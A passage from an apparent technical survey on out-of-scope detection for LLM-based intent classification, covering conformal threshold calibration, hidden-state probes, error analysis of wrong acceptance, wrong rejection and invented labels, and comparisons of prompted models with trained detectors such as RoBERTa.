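There is little evidence on how many samples are enough. In *ELOQ*, Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini judge whether a reply pointed out that a question could not be answered from a given news article. A majority vote over three samples raised accuracy from 97.35% to 98.23%, and nine samples gave the same result as three. The test had 113 questions, so the gain was a single question. The experiment measured the accuracy of the vote, so it is only weak evidence of how well the vote share would rank messages.

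Agreement can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If it treats "bill_balance" as covering due dates, nine samples will all give the wrong label for "when is my bill due". Changing the order of the labels between calls removes one source of false agreement. Saeed and colleagues did this with Qwen3-0.6B and used the change in its probabilities as one input to a predictor of errors. The extra pass doubled the computation for scoring and helped very little. Without this input, the area under the curve of errors against coverage rose from 0.2265 to 0.2307, where lower is better.

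### Setting the threshold from in-scope messages

A threshold of 0.5 has no special meaning for any of these scores. *Split-conformal calibration* sets the threshold from the scores of known in-scope messages, and works even if the scores are badly calibrated:

1. Collect $M$ in-scope messages that played no part in writing the prompt, and score them.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the false alarm rate $\varepsilon$ to allow, and take the score at position $\lceil (M+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$ as the threshold $\tau$.
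4. Flag a new message if $S(x)>\tau$.

With $M=99$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the position is $\lceil 100\times0.95\rceil=95$, so the threshold is the 95th lowest score and four of the 99 scores lie above it. Now a new in-scope message arrives. If it comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The bank flags it only if it takes one of the top five, which happens 5% of the time. In general,

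$$P\big(S(x)>\tau\mid x\text{ in scope}\big)\le\varepsilon.$$

*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of calibration and gives a slightly looser bound of $\varepsilon+1/(M+1)$, or 6% in this example.

The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration samples the bank might have drawn. With samples of 99 messages, the false alarm rate varies around 5% with a standard deviation of about two points, and roughly one sample in ten gives a rate above 8%. With 999 messages, the standard deviation is 0.7 points. On five in-scope datasets, Li and colleagues aimed for a false alarm rate of 5% and measured rates between 1.1% and 8.6%.

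A lower target requires more messages. The bank with 1 out-of-scope message in 100 needed a false alarm rate below about 0.9% for half of its flags to be correct. With $M=99$ and $\varepsilon=0.009$, the formula sets the threshold at the 100th score, but there are only 99. The bank would need at least 111 messages, and many more for a stable threshold.

The method therefore needs in-scope data, even if the prompt remains zero-shot. The messages don't need intent labels, but someone has to confirm that each one fits the label set. Leaving in a few out-of-scope messages by mistake would mostly make the detector flag fewer messages. If one of the 99 messages were out of scope and had the highest score, the expected false alarm rate would fall to about 4%, and recall would fall too. The guarantee doesn't cover recall, which the bank can measure only with out-of-scope messages.

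Coarse scores also weaken the method. Suppose the model states percentages, and 70 of the 99 in-scope messages get 0, 20 get 10 and 9 get 90. The 95th score is 90, so the bank flags only messages above 90. If the model also gives 90 to most out-of-scope messages, the detector misses them. Lowering the threshold to 10 would flag nine of the 99 in-scope messages, and no threshold would flag close to 5% of them. The bank could break ties at random, but then it would treat messages with identical scores differently.

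### When the guarantee fails

The calculation assumes that the calibration messages and future in-scope messages are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. A change in how customers write can break this assumption. Li and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B (2024) paraphrase 500 Banking77 messages without changing their intent. They then tested several scores based on a model's internal vectors, with thresholds set for 5% false alarms. The Mahalanobis distance rejected all the paraphrases, and the nearest-neighbour distance rejected 73%. Prompting a model to judge meaning might be less sensitive to wording, but the bank would have to test that on its own messages.

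A change in class frequencies can also make the threshold unreliable, because some intents get higher suspicion scores than others. Saeed and colleagues simulated such changes with news topics. Monitors based on confidence or on the inputs' vectors detected at most 1% of them. Another test compared the predicted labels in a window of 50 items with their usual frequencies. With Qwen3-0.6B, it detected 95% of the changes and raised a false alarm in 6% of the streams where nothing had changed. With Qwen3-4B, those rates were 99% and 10%. Detection took about 36 items.

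Some systems need to limit the share of accepted messages that get a wrong answer, including in-scope messages given the wrong label. *Learn-then-Test* does this by testing candidate thresholds on labelled data. Rafe and Das want an error rate of at most 5%, with 90% confidence. They test 50 candidates with an exact binomial test and divide the allowed 10% chance of wrongly passing a threshold equally among them. A threshold with no errors in $n$ accepted answers passes only if $0.95^n\le0.1/50$, so even in this best case it needs at least 122 accepted answers.

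This guarantee also depends on future data resembling the calibration data. When Saeed and colleagues tested a certified threshold on the top probability with shifted data, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 15 of 27 tests with Qwen3-0.6B and in 5 of 27 with Qwen3-4B. The smaller model's average error rate was 16.0%. A learned score that also used the gap between the top two options and the number of options reduced the failures to 5 for the smaller model and 3 for the larger one. For the bank, rechecking the threshold whenever its products or customers change is more useful than getting a stronger certificate on old data.

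### Does the model represent more than it says?

A model may encode that a message fits no label and still answer with one. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Miao and Ungar recently found that a model's internal signals for calibration and for stated confidence lie in unrelated directions. If so, a better prompt might not bring out what the model encodes. Several studies read the model's internal vectors instead of its reply, which requires open weights or a provider that exposes those vectors.

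Peng and colleagues study questions about news articles, where a question is out of scope if the article doesn't contain the answer. They gave the model the article and question, added a token it had never used in training, and took that token's vector from the last layer. They then trained a small two-layer network to classify the vectors. On 216 questions checked by people, the classifier did better than asking the model directly for Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B (all 2024). With the 3B model, it was about as accurate as prompting Llama 3.1 70B or GPT-4o mini.

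The comparison favours the classifiers, which learned from roughly 15,000 labelled questions, about half of them out of scope. The direct prompt also asked only whether the question mentioned people, places or other entities missing from the article, and a question that mentions none can still be unanswerable from the article. But training can't fully explain the classifiers' advantage, because a classifier on GPT-2 did no better than chance. The larger models' vectors must contain useful information that GPT-2's don't.

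The two-step method from Arora and colleagues needs in-scope examples but no out-of-scope ones. It first prompts Mistral 7B to choose the best label, with no reject option. It then compares the vector of the last prompt token with the vectors of training messages under that label. If the average cosine similarity is too low, the message counts as out of scope. Each table cell below gives the result for the ordinary prompt, then for the two-step method.

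| Dataset | Out-of-scope recall | In-scope accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress | 46.5% → 71.5% | 84.2% → 76.7% |
| Curekart | 37.6% → 78.2% | 86.3% → 73.6% |
| Powerplay11 | 20.5% → 95.0% | 68.9% → 41.1% |

Recall and overall accuracy rose on all three, but in-scope accuracy fell. By these figures, the two-step method is more accurate overall only when more than about 23% of messages are out of scope on SOFMattress, 24% on Curekart and 27% on Powerplay11. At the bank's 1%, this threshold would lose far more correct answers on in-scope messages than it would gain on out-of-scope ones. The method produces a graded score, so the bank could choose a stricter cutoff for rejection and keep more in-scope messages, as Arora and colleagues point out. The second step adds about 300 milliseconds on their hardware.

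*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) measured graded scores directly. The researchers took the banking and travel intents from CLINC150 and withheld half of the intents in each domain. They tested two scores on the original LLaMA models (2023) without fine-tuning. One used the cosine distance between the last token's vector and those of in-scope validation messages, and the other used the probability of the first token of each label name. The table gives the AUROCs.

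| Model | Banking: cosine | Banking: label probability | Travel: cosine | Travel: label probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.891 | 0.720 | 0.887 | 0.584 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.903 | 0.739 | 0.922 | 0.639 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.910 | 0.733 | 0.928 | 0.650 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.956 | 0.823 | 0.976 | 0.739 |

Cosine distance scored highest in every case, and on far inputs it reached at least 0.990 even with the 7B model. Liu and colleagues suggest that it works well because these models' vectors spread out in many directions, while those of BERT-type models cluster in a narrow cone. Scoring by label probability was harder than it would be with a normal prompt, because the template contained the message but no list of labels. The results show that the vectors separate the two groups of intents, but not that they do so better than a good prompt.

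*SCOPE* (June 2026) goes further and learns which direction to read. For each layer $\ell$, Li and colleagues fit

$$S_\ell(x)=\sigma\big(w_\ell^\top z_\ell(x)+b_\ell\big),$$

where $z_\ell(x)$ is the last token's vector, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and training on in-scope and out-of-scope examples sets $w_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. They keep the layer with the highest AUROC on development data and set a conformal threshold from separate in-scope messages. On a Banking77 split with Llama 2 7B (2023), this linear readout reached an AUROC of 0.958, against 0.671 for the Mahalanobis distance, and cut FPR95 from 83% to 18%. It added only 1.5% to the time of a pass through the model.

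Unlike the Mahalanobis distance and a zero-shot prompt, the readout is trained on out-of-scope examples. Its score is evidence that the model encodes a difference between in-scope and out-of-scope messages, but not that the model's answer to a prompt would reflect it.

Even the 0.958 result is less firm than it looks. In another experiment in the paper, with 38 known Banking77 intents and 39 withheld ones, the linear readout reached only 0.45, worse than chance, while the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.70. Li and colleagues attribute the low scores to the fine distinctions between intents, but the first test used Banking77 too, and they don't explain why the results differ so much. Their baselines also look weak. Cosine distance scored 0.534 on their CLINC150 banking test, although Liu and colleagues got 0.891 on a similar test with an older model of the same size. On Banking77, cosine distance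 and the energy score have identical AUROC and FPR95, which may be a copying error.

A bank that runs an open model and has saved some past out-of-scope messages could train such a readout with little compute. But the weights $w_\ell$ are specific to one label set, so the bank would have to refit them whenever it adds an intent.

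## Finding the errors: wrong acceptance, wrong rejection and invented labels

Recall and the false alarm rate measure how often a detector is wrong. Finding out why, and what to change in the prompt, requires reading individual errors. In a *wrong acceptance*, the model gives an out-of-scope message one of the listed labels. In a *wrong rejection*, it answers "unknown" to a message that a label covers. It can also return an *invented label*, which is neither on the list nor "unknown".

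### Five real errors

Wang and colleagues give examples of errors that ChatGPT, running a GPT-3.5 model from March 2023, made on Banking77 and CLINC150. The last column adds a way to recognise each kind of error.

| Error | Query | Correct answer | ChatGPT's answer | How to spot it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False association | Can you tell me if my topup has been cancelled? | unknown | top_up_by_bank_transfer_charge | The label includes something the customer never mentioned, here a charge |
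| Shifted focus | How do I transfer funds from my American Express into my account? | supported_cards_and_currencies | unknown | When asked for a reason, the model gives a detail that doesn't affect the label |
| Missing domain knowledge | What happened to where my top-up was canceled? | unknown | declined_transfer | The label would fit only if two banking terms meant the same thing |
| Ambiguous label name | I don't understand how to top up my account | unknown | A listed intent | People who see only the label names disagree about the answer |
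| Invented label | how many prime numbers are there between 0 and 100 | unknown | math | The answer matches nothing on the list |

Wang and colleagues attribute most of the errors to a conflict between the model's general knowledge and the definitions the task requires. They don't count the errors of each type, so it is unclear which fix would help most.

The error types are also open to interpretation. In the American Express example, they say the model wrongly focused on which account "my account" meant. But the label's name mentions only supported cards and currencies, while the customer asks how to move money, so a person who had never seen Banking77's training examples might also answer "unknown". The bank can check by adding a description of the label and running the message again. If the answer changes, the label's name was probably the problem.

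### Choosing an option when none is right

Multiple-choice tests can isolate wrong acceptance if researchers delete the correct option from each question and check whether the model rejects all the others. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* did this with 1,118 maths questions, each with nine options left. The prompt included an instruction to abstain if no option was correct and a scoring rule of 4 points for a right answer, minus 1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

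The nine models, from 2025 and 2026, still chose an invalid option in 9.9% to 52.2% of cases. The second column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly all three times before the deletion.

| Model | Invalid choices, all questions | Invalid choices, questions it had reliably answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 14.4% | 12.8% |
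| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 31.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 52.2% | 45.5% |

The two columns are close, so inability to work out the answer explains only a small part of the failure. On one question, GPT-5 mini calculated the sum of a series as 1.58198, found no such option and chose 1.618 as the closest. On another, it worked out the right answer, 3, but chose 6, the answer to a better-known problem, because it assumed that problem was the intended one. A bank's model could make the second kind of mistake by treating "when is my bill due" as a question about how much the customer owes.

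Changing the penalty had little effect. With deductions of 0.5, 1 and 2 points, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose an invalid option on 9.1% to 10.2% of the questions it had reliably answered. This may be partly because guessing still raises the expected score when the chance of being right is modest. With a deduction of $c$ points, that chance must be above $c/(4+c)$, which is 20% for one point and 33% for two. The scoring can't explain the series example, where the model's own calculation ruled out every option.

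The wording of the instruction mattered much more. The rate for Gemini 3.0 Flash was 31.2% when the prompt mentioned only that the scoring rule allowed abstaining, 32.5% when the model was told to abstain if unsure, and 9.1% when it was told to abstain if no choice was correct. The last instruction also worked best for the other five models in this comparison. A prompt for label sets should therefore state plainly that the input may not fit any label.

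Other studies found the same weakness in different settings. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on questions whose correct option had been replaced with "None of the above". DeepSeek-V3's (2024) score fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), eleven models answered between 12% and 97.5% of questions that had no correct option, even though the instructions allowed "none". Gemini 3.8 Flash did best on every benchmark in that study.

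When no listed label is correct, models sometimes choose a well-known or plausible one instead of rejecting them all. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B (2024) chose "None of the Above" only 3.2% of the time when it was correct on one dataset, and mostly picked well-known names instead. In *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026), models answering questions about videos gave "None of the above" a probability near zero and chose the most plausible wrong answer with high confidence. A threshold of 0.3 on the probability of the reject option would catch few errors like these.

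### How far the comparison with label sets goes

Deleting the correct option from a question is like withholding a class from a label set. In both cases, the model has to reject the best remaining item because it isn't good enough. In maths, the model can calculate the answer first and then look for it on the list, but it can't calculate whether "bill_balance" covers due dates, because that depends on how the bank defines the label.

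Maths tests may underestimate how often models make errors on label sets. GPT-5 mini chose an invalid option 46.5% of the time on questions from many subjects and 14.4% of the time in maths, although the multi-subject questions also had fewer options. Tam and colleagues found a smaller drop in maths than in subjects such as business ethics.

In another way, the tests may be too hard. Exam writers choose wrong options to tempt someone answering that particular question. A bank uses the same labels for every message, and many out-of-scope messages are far from all of them. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) measured how much this matters by removing every correct choice from lists and adding "none of the above". When the remaining choices were random, models picked "none of the above" in 93% to 100% of cases. When they were the original wrong choices, the rate was 79% to 88% on HotpotQA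 and only 7% to 37% on ECtHR, a set of human rights cases. This resembles the difference between far and near out-of-scope messages.

Exam questions also nearly always have a correct option, so a model may treat the lack of one as a mistake in the question. The same reasoning doesn't apply to customers' messages, which may not fit any of the known labels.

Both kinds of test can leave a right answer on the list by accident. In one maths question the labelled answer was 1:04, but the options also included 15:60, which is the same ratio. The penalty study excluded 119 of 1,237 questions because of labelling errors or alternative correct options. Without that filter, GPT-5 mini's rate of invalid choices would have been 20.2% instead of 14.4%. Overlapping intents in Banking77 cause the same problem.

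These experiments show that a model that can give the right answer may still fail to reject a list that omits it. They don't predict the model's recall on a particular label set.

### Training a model to reason

*AbstentionBench* contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some that leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine. The study compared two reasoning models from 2025, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the instruction-tuned models they came from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in maths and science, where it improved accuracy. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy further but didn't improve abstention, and sometimes made it worse.

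The models' reasoning often included doubts, but their final answers were still definite. The researchers suspect the training rewards confident answers too strongly. A system prompt describing when not to answer helped both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

The questions are open-ended and have no label list. Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it was 88% accurate on a sample that people checked. The result is a reason to test reasoning models for wrong acceptance, but it does not show how often they will make that error on a bank's messages.

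Asking an ordinary model to reason in the prompt can instead reduce wrong acceptances. In the penalty study, GPT-4.1 mini chose an invalid option 58.4% of the time when it had to answer without an explanation and 31.0% when it reasoned first. Reasoning can let the model notice that no option matches, but the model must still act on that finding. If the bank's model returns its reasoning, a reviewer can search the reasoning for accepted messages for phrases such as "not an exact match". Some of the messages found this way will be in scope, because models also express doubt about correct answers.

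### Rejecting too much

A model can also use the reject option too often. *MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026) had four chatbots sort Bengali social media comments into seven topics and "Other", with instructions to choose "Other" when the category was unclear. People labelled 500 of the comments under the same instructions and put 291 in "Other".

These totals also give a lower limit on the errors. People gave 209 comments a topic, but Grok gave only 59 a topic. Even if all 59 were among those 209, Grok put the other 150 in "Other", so its wrong rejection rate was at least 72%. The same subtraction gives the lower limits for the other models.

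| Annotator | Comments in "Other" | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 291 | |
| Grok | 441 | 72% wrong rejection |
| ChatGPT | 427 | 65% wrong rejection |
| Gemini | 390 | 47% wrong rejection |
| Claude | 169 | 42% wrong acceptance |

Pramanik and colleagues blame the instructions for the overuse of "Other", but they didn't test a version without the default rule. Claude used "Other" too rarely under the same instructions, so the rule can't be the whole explanation. Their average over the four models, 1.2 times the human count, hides this difference. "Other" also combined unclear comments with clear ones on unlisted topics, so the counts don't show which kind led to the errors.

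*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) shows another way models can reject too much. When researchers added "None of the above" to questions about international crises, models chose it in 19% of responses on escalation and 39% in other areas. The models also wrote what they would recommend instead, and coders could match most of these alternatives to an option already on the list. Often the models had combined options or attached conditions. Similarly, a model sorting a bank's messages may answer "unknown" to "send £50 to my sister and tell me what's left", because the message asks for two listed services and neither label covers both.

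Offering a reject option can itself cause some rejections. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" to true-or-false logic questions that all had a definite answer. Across three models, accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 points, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. Replacing "Unknown" with "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, and one model wrote that it would use the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". On questions with four options, adding "Unknown" made little difference.

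They argue that much of this abstention isn't genuine uncertainty, because the models got about 66% of the questions right when they had to choose true or false. But guessing alone would give 50%. If a model knew the answer to a share $k$ of these questions and guessed the rest, then $k+\tfrac12(1-k)=0.66$, so $k$ is about 32%. By that estimate, abstaining was reasonable on about two thirds of them. The effect was weaker in the larger models of the Gemma family. For the bank, the result is most relevant to prompts that ask whether a message is in scope and allow "yes", "no" or "can't tell". The bank should compare the wrong rejection rate with and without the "can't tell" option.

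Training against wrong acceptance can increase wrong rejection. Tam and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B (2024) on questions that included "None of the above". With preference training, its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when that option was correct, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when that option was wrong.

### Labels that aren't on the list

When Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT all 150 CLINC150 intents, it returned an invented label for about 8.49% of test inputs. They suggest that the long prompt made it miss part of the instructions. One invented label, "Math", is a sensible description of a question about prime numbers, so the model interpreted the message correctly but didn't follow the rule about what to return.

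More recent models still invent labels, although the tasks differ too much to show a trend. *Zero-MELO* (2026) asked GPT-4o mini (2024) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) to classify small gestures in video clips using exact names from a list. Between 0.79% and 7.89% of clips received at least one label that didn't match, such as "Touching forehead". Fine-tuning doesn't completely prevent this. In *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation* (2026), a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters invented labels for 0.26% of test items. Many looked plausible, such as "shipping-issue", so a person reading the results could easily miss them, but a program that compares each answer with the list will catch them.

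The program also needs a rule for handling mismatches. It can safely correct capital letters or a missing underscore, but replacing an invented label with the most similar listed one is risky. "Math" might become "calculator", which would turn a recognisable failure into a wrong acceptance.

Treating every invented label as a rejection can distort the results. If Wang and colleagues used all 5,500 CLINC150 test queries, an invented-label rate of 8.49% is about 467 answers. Counting these as rejections would raise recall by 47 points if they were all on out-of-scope queries, or add 10 points to the false alarm rate if they were all on in-scope queries.

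Some replies contain no usable answer. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) lists replies that stop before giving a label, give two different answers, or contradict their own explanation. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* counts unfinished and unreadable replies separately from abstentions, which is good practice. A scoring program can also be too strict about format. In the same study, accepting only the exact answer format cut GPT-4.1 mini's measured accuracy on the original questions from 95.3% to 70.9%.

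Restricting the model's output to the listed labels and "unknown" prevents invented labels. The bank should still check the messages that previously got invented labels, because some may now get a wrong label.

### A short audit

The first step is to build a confusion table with a separate column for answers that aren't on the list. In this invented example, the bank tests 300 in-scope and 100 out-of-scope messages.

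| True class | Correct label | Wrong listed label | "unknown" | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | 255 | 21 | 18 | 6 |
| Out of scope | – | 34 | 57 | 9 |

If the program counts only explicit rejections, recall is 57% and the false alarm rate is 6%. If it also counts unlisted answers as rejections, recall rises to 66% and the false alarm rate to 8%. The bank should choose the rule it will use in the live system and report the unlisted answers separately.

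The second step is to read the 34 wrongly accepted messages, grouped by the label the model gave them. If 15 are under "transfer" and most of those are about crypto wallets, the description of "transfer" needs a clearer limit. If the 34 are spread over many labels, the general rule for rejecting a message is a more likely cause. Some messages may fit their label after all, in which case they are mislabeled in the test set.

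*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) shows what grouping can reveal. In a dataset on political violence, "Other" made up only 6.5% of items, so its errors barely affected the overall score. Two language models did worst on "Other", and both mainly confused it with "Assassination". Small samples were enough to find this, since "Other" had the lowest F1 in 96% of 200 random draws of 20 items per class, and the same confusion appeared in 97%. Clearer definitions written for one model also improved the second model's results on "Other".

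A person should do this reading. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models checked the output of other language models, and 26% of the invalid labels got past all 14.

The third step is to rerun the test with the labels, including the reject option, in a different order. The bank should first repeat the test with the original order to see how many answers change by chance. It should then compare the answers message by message, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. If 12 out-of-scope messages switch from a label to "unknown" and 11 switch back, recall rises by only one point although 23 answers have changed.

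The order of the options may have little effect when there are few of them. In experiments by Ling and colleagues, moving "Unknown" changed the abstention rate by at most 4.1 points. Longer lists need more care because models tend to favour labels near the start. Messages whose label changes with the order are good candidates for a second check or human review. If a message gets the same wrong label in every order, the label more likely needs a better description or a rule that separates it from similar labels.

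## Comparing prompted models with trained detectors

Published comparisons disagree. Trained detectors did far better than ChatGPT on withheld banking intents, but several newer prompted models have caught more out-of-scope messages than small trained classifiers. The table lists the main comparisons by date.

| Study | Test | Data for the trained detector | Prompted model | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
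| Wang and colleagues | Banking77, half the intents withheld | All training queries for the known intents | ChatGPT: recall 22% | UniNL: recall 78% |
| Arora and colleagues | Six sets of real queries | Labelled examples, plus altered copies marked out of scope | Mistral Large: average recall 64% | SetFit: average recall 49% |
| Yang and colleagues | Five datasets, each with one unnamed category | Texts from the known categories, without labels | GPT-4o: average AUROC 0.88 | Best of 18 on each dataset: average AUROC 0.88 |
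| Rodrigues and Vas | CLINC150 with its own out-of-scope queries | 15,000 in-scope and 250 out-of-scope queries | Claude Haiku 4.5: recall 86% | RoBERTa: recall 58% |

The rows differ in much more than the model, and recall alone can reward a detector for rejecting too readily.

### ChatGPT on withheld banking intents

Wang and colleagues compared ChatGPT, a GPT-3.5 model, with three trained detectors, SCL, KNN-CL and UniNL. All three detectors use the full training data for the known intents to train an encoder that gives messages with the same intent similar representations. ChatGPT was given only the intents' names. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the published recall and F1.

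| Banking77 intents known | ChatGPT: recall | ChatGPT: false alarms | UniNL: recall | UniNL: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 39% | 8% | 93% | 21% |
| 50% | 22% | 10% | 78% | 15% |
| 75% | 16% | 9% | 86% | 16% |

UniNL rejected more messages of both kinds, so some of its lead could come from a looser threshold. A rough correction is to assume that each detector's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread for in-scope and out-of-scope messages. As the threshold moves, this quantity then stays constant:

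$$d=\Phi^{-1}(r)-\Phi^{-1}(f),$$

where $r$ is recall, $f$ is the false alarm rate and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With half the intents known, ChatGPT's $d$ is about 0.53. At UniNL's false alarm rate of 15%, ChatGPT would catch about 31% of the out-of-scope messages, still far below UniNL's 78%.

The other two detectors are harder to use as evidence. With half the intents known, KNN-CL has an in-scope accuracy of 85.1% and a recall of 85.3%, but an overall accuracy of only 82.0%. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the other two figures and should lie between them, so at least one of the three must be wrong.

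A different problem with the CLINC150 results is that the detectors may have been tested on different out-of-scope queries, in which case the scores do not compare them on the same task. If $s$ is the in-scope share of the test, overall accuracy is $s$ times in-scope accuracy plus $(1-s)$ times out-of-scope recall. With half the intents known, solving for $s$ gives 50% for ChatGPT, 69% for UniNL and 41% for both SCL and KNN-CL. Those shares would result if ChatGPT was tested on withheld intents, UniNL on the dataset's own 1,000 out-of-scope queries, and SCL and KNN-CL on both.

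Given only five intents and five examples of each, ChatGPT came within about two points of UniNL's recall and raised fewer than half as many false alarms. Even this early model could therefore compete with a trained detector, but not when it was given only the label names for a long list of similar intents.

### Real queries, with examples in the prompt

Arora and colleagues tested seven language models on the three HINT3 chatbots and three private shopping datasets. As in their experiment on label breadth, the prompts were not zero-shot and the trained baseline was SetFit. The better version of SetFit was also trained on out-of-scope examples, made by deleting keywords in training sentences or replacing the keywords with random letters.

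| Dataset | Mistral Large | Claude 3 Haiku | SetFit with altered sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress | 65% | 74% | 68% |
| Curekart | 77% | 72% | 59% |
| Powerplay11 | 60% | 56% | 67% |
| ALC | 95% | 96% | 84% |
| ADP | 62% | 59% | 15% |
| OADP | 27% | 4% | 0% |
| Average recall | 64% | 60% | 49% |

About four fifths of Mistral Large's lead over SetFit in average recall comes from two datasets, ADP and OADP, which contain only 91 and 56 out-of-scope queries. Mistral Large caught 56 of these queries in ADP and 15 in OADP, while SetFit caught 14 in ADP and none in OADP. On the other four datasets, average recall was 74% for Mistral Large and 70% for SetFit.

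OADP is also an unusual test for a trained detector, because SetFit was trained on queries to a shopping assistant and then tested on questions from a forum. The result is evidence that SetFit performed poorly on messages from a new source. It is weaker evidence of how a detector would perform for a bank that trains it on its own customers' messages.

On Powerplay11, SetFit had higher recall than all seven language models. Without the altered sentences, its recall rose to 80%, but its overall F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.61. Since 72% of this test is out of scope, a detector that rejects readily will do well on recall. Mistral Large had a slightly better overall F1 than either version of SetFit, at 0.67.

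Arora and colleagues do not give false alarm rates for the comparison, so readers cannot match the systems' thresholds. They also report the best results from a search over settings for both approaches, so all the scores may be somewhat higher than they would be on new queries.

### One unnamed category

The benchmark *AD-LLM* avoids the threshold problem by comparing AUROCs. Its 18 baselines learn only from texts in the known categories. Many turn each text into a vector with an OpenAI embedding model and then apply a general method for finding unusual points. LUNAR, for example, uses a graph of neighbouring points, and ECOD uses the distribution of values along each dimension. In this comparison, the language models get only the names of the known categories.

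| Dataset | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Best trained baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.933 | 0.910 | 0.923 (LUNAR) |
| BBC News | 0.957 | 0.821 | 0.973 (LUNAR) |
| IMDB Reviews | 0.935 | 0.854 | 0.737 (ECOD) |
| N24 News | 0.767 | 0.821 | 0.832 (LUNAR) |
| SMS Spam | 0.794 | 0.880 | 0.940 (DATE) |

When the prompt did not name the unknown category, GPT-4o (2024) beat the best baseline on two of the five datasets and DeepSeek-V3 (2024) on one. When the prompt did name it, GPT-4o beat the best baseline on all five and DeepSeek-V3 on four. Yang and colleagues write that both models "consistently outperform baselines", which is a fair description only of the second set of runs.

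The comparison also puts the language models at a disadvantage, because it picks the best of 18 baselines separately for each dataset. Someone building a detector would have to choose one baseline without seeing the test results. If they always chose LUNAR with OpenAI embeddings, GPT-4o would beat it on three datasets. The third is SMS Spam, where the second-best baseline reached only 0.786.

### Claude Haiku 4.5 and RoBERTa on CLINC150

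In the newest direct comparison, Rodrigues and Vas gave Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) all 150 CLINC150 labels and no examples. They compared it with RoBERTa, which they fine-tuned on 15,250 queries, 100 for each intent and 250 out-of-scope. RoBERTa learned an extra "unknown" class from the out-of-scope queries.

Claude's recall of 85.6% means that it caught 856 of the 1,000 out-of-scope test queries and missed 144. If $TP$ is the number caught, $FN$ the number missed and $FP$ the number of false alarms, then

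$$F_1=\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN},\qquad FP=\frac{2TP}{F_1}-2TP-FN.$$

Claude caught 856 out-of-distribution inputs and missed 144, so its F1 of 85.0% implies about 158 false alarms ($1712/0.85-1712-144$). RoBERTa caught 581 and missed 419, so its F1 of 73.0% implies about 11 false alarms ($1162/0.73-1162-419$).

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope queries caught, of 1,000 | 856 | 581 |
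| In-scope queries wrongly rejected, of 4,500 | 158 (3.5%) | 11 (0.2%) |
| In-scope queries given the wrong label, of 4,500 | 328 (7.3%) | 169 (3.8%) |
| Flags that are correct | 84% | 98% |

RoBERTa rejected queries far less often. It rejected a query only when "unknown" was the most probable class, and Rodrigues and Vas did not set a separate threshold. The training data probably contributed, because only 1.6% of the training queries were out of scope, compared with 18% of the test queries.

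Lowering the threshold on RoBERTa's probability for "unknown" would catch more out-of-scope queries but raise more false alarms. Under the same normal assumption as before, RoBERTa would catch about 89% at Claude's false alarm rate. If the out-of-scope scores were 1.4 times as spread out as the in-scope ones, it would catch about 82%. Claude's 86% lies between these estimates, so its large lead in recall could be entirely due to flagging queries more readily. Both estimates assume a distribution for RoBERTa's scores, which could be checked only against the scores themselves.

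Rodrigues and Vas found no significant difference in overall accuracy between RoBERTa (89.1%) and Claude (88.5%). This result depends on the share of out-of-scope queries in the test. Claude's in-scope accuracy was 6.8 points lower than RoBERTa's and its out-of-scope recall was 27.5 points higher, so their overall accuracy would be equal if $6.8/(6.8+27.5)$, or about 20%, of queries were out of scope. The share in CLINC150 is close to that.

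If 1 message in 100 is out of scope, as at the bank, the same rates mean that Claude would correctly flag 86 out of 10,000 messages and wrongly flag about 348. RoBERTa would correctly flag 58 and wrongly flag about 24, and it would also label more of the in-scope messages correctly. If the bank had this much training data, RoBERTa would probably be the better choice unless missing out-of-scope messages would cause serious problems.

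### Newer trained detectors

Trained detectors have improved too, but two recent papers on them do not test a prompted model. Rashwan and colleagues' DROID combines two sentence encoders and learns from artificial out-of-scope examples. The detector in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* takes vectors from a small encoder without training it further. It divides the examples of each intent into two clusters and gives each cluster a radius

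$$r=\mu+\lambda\sigma,$$

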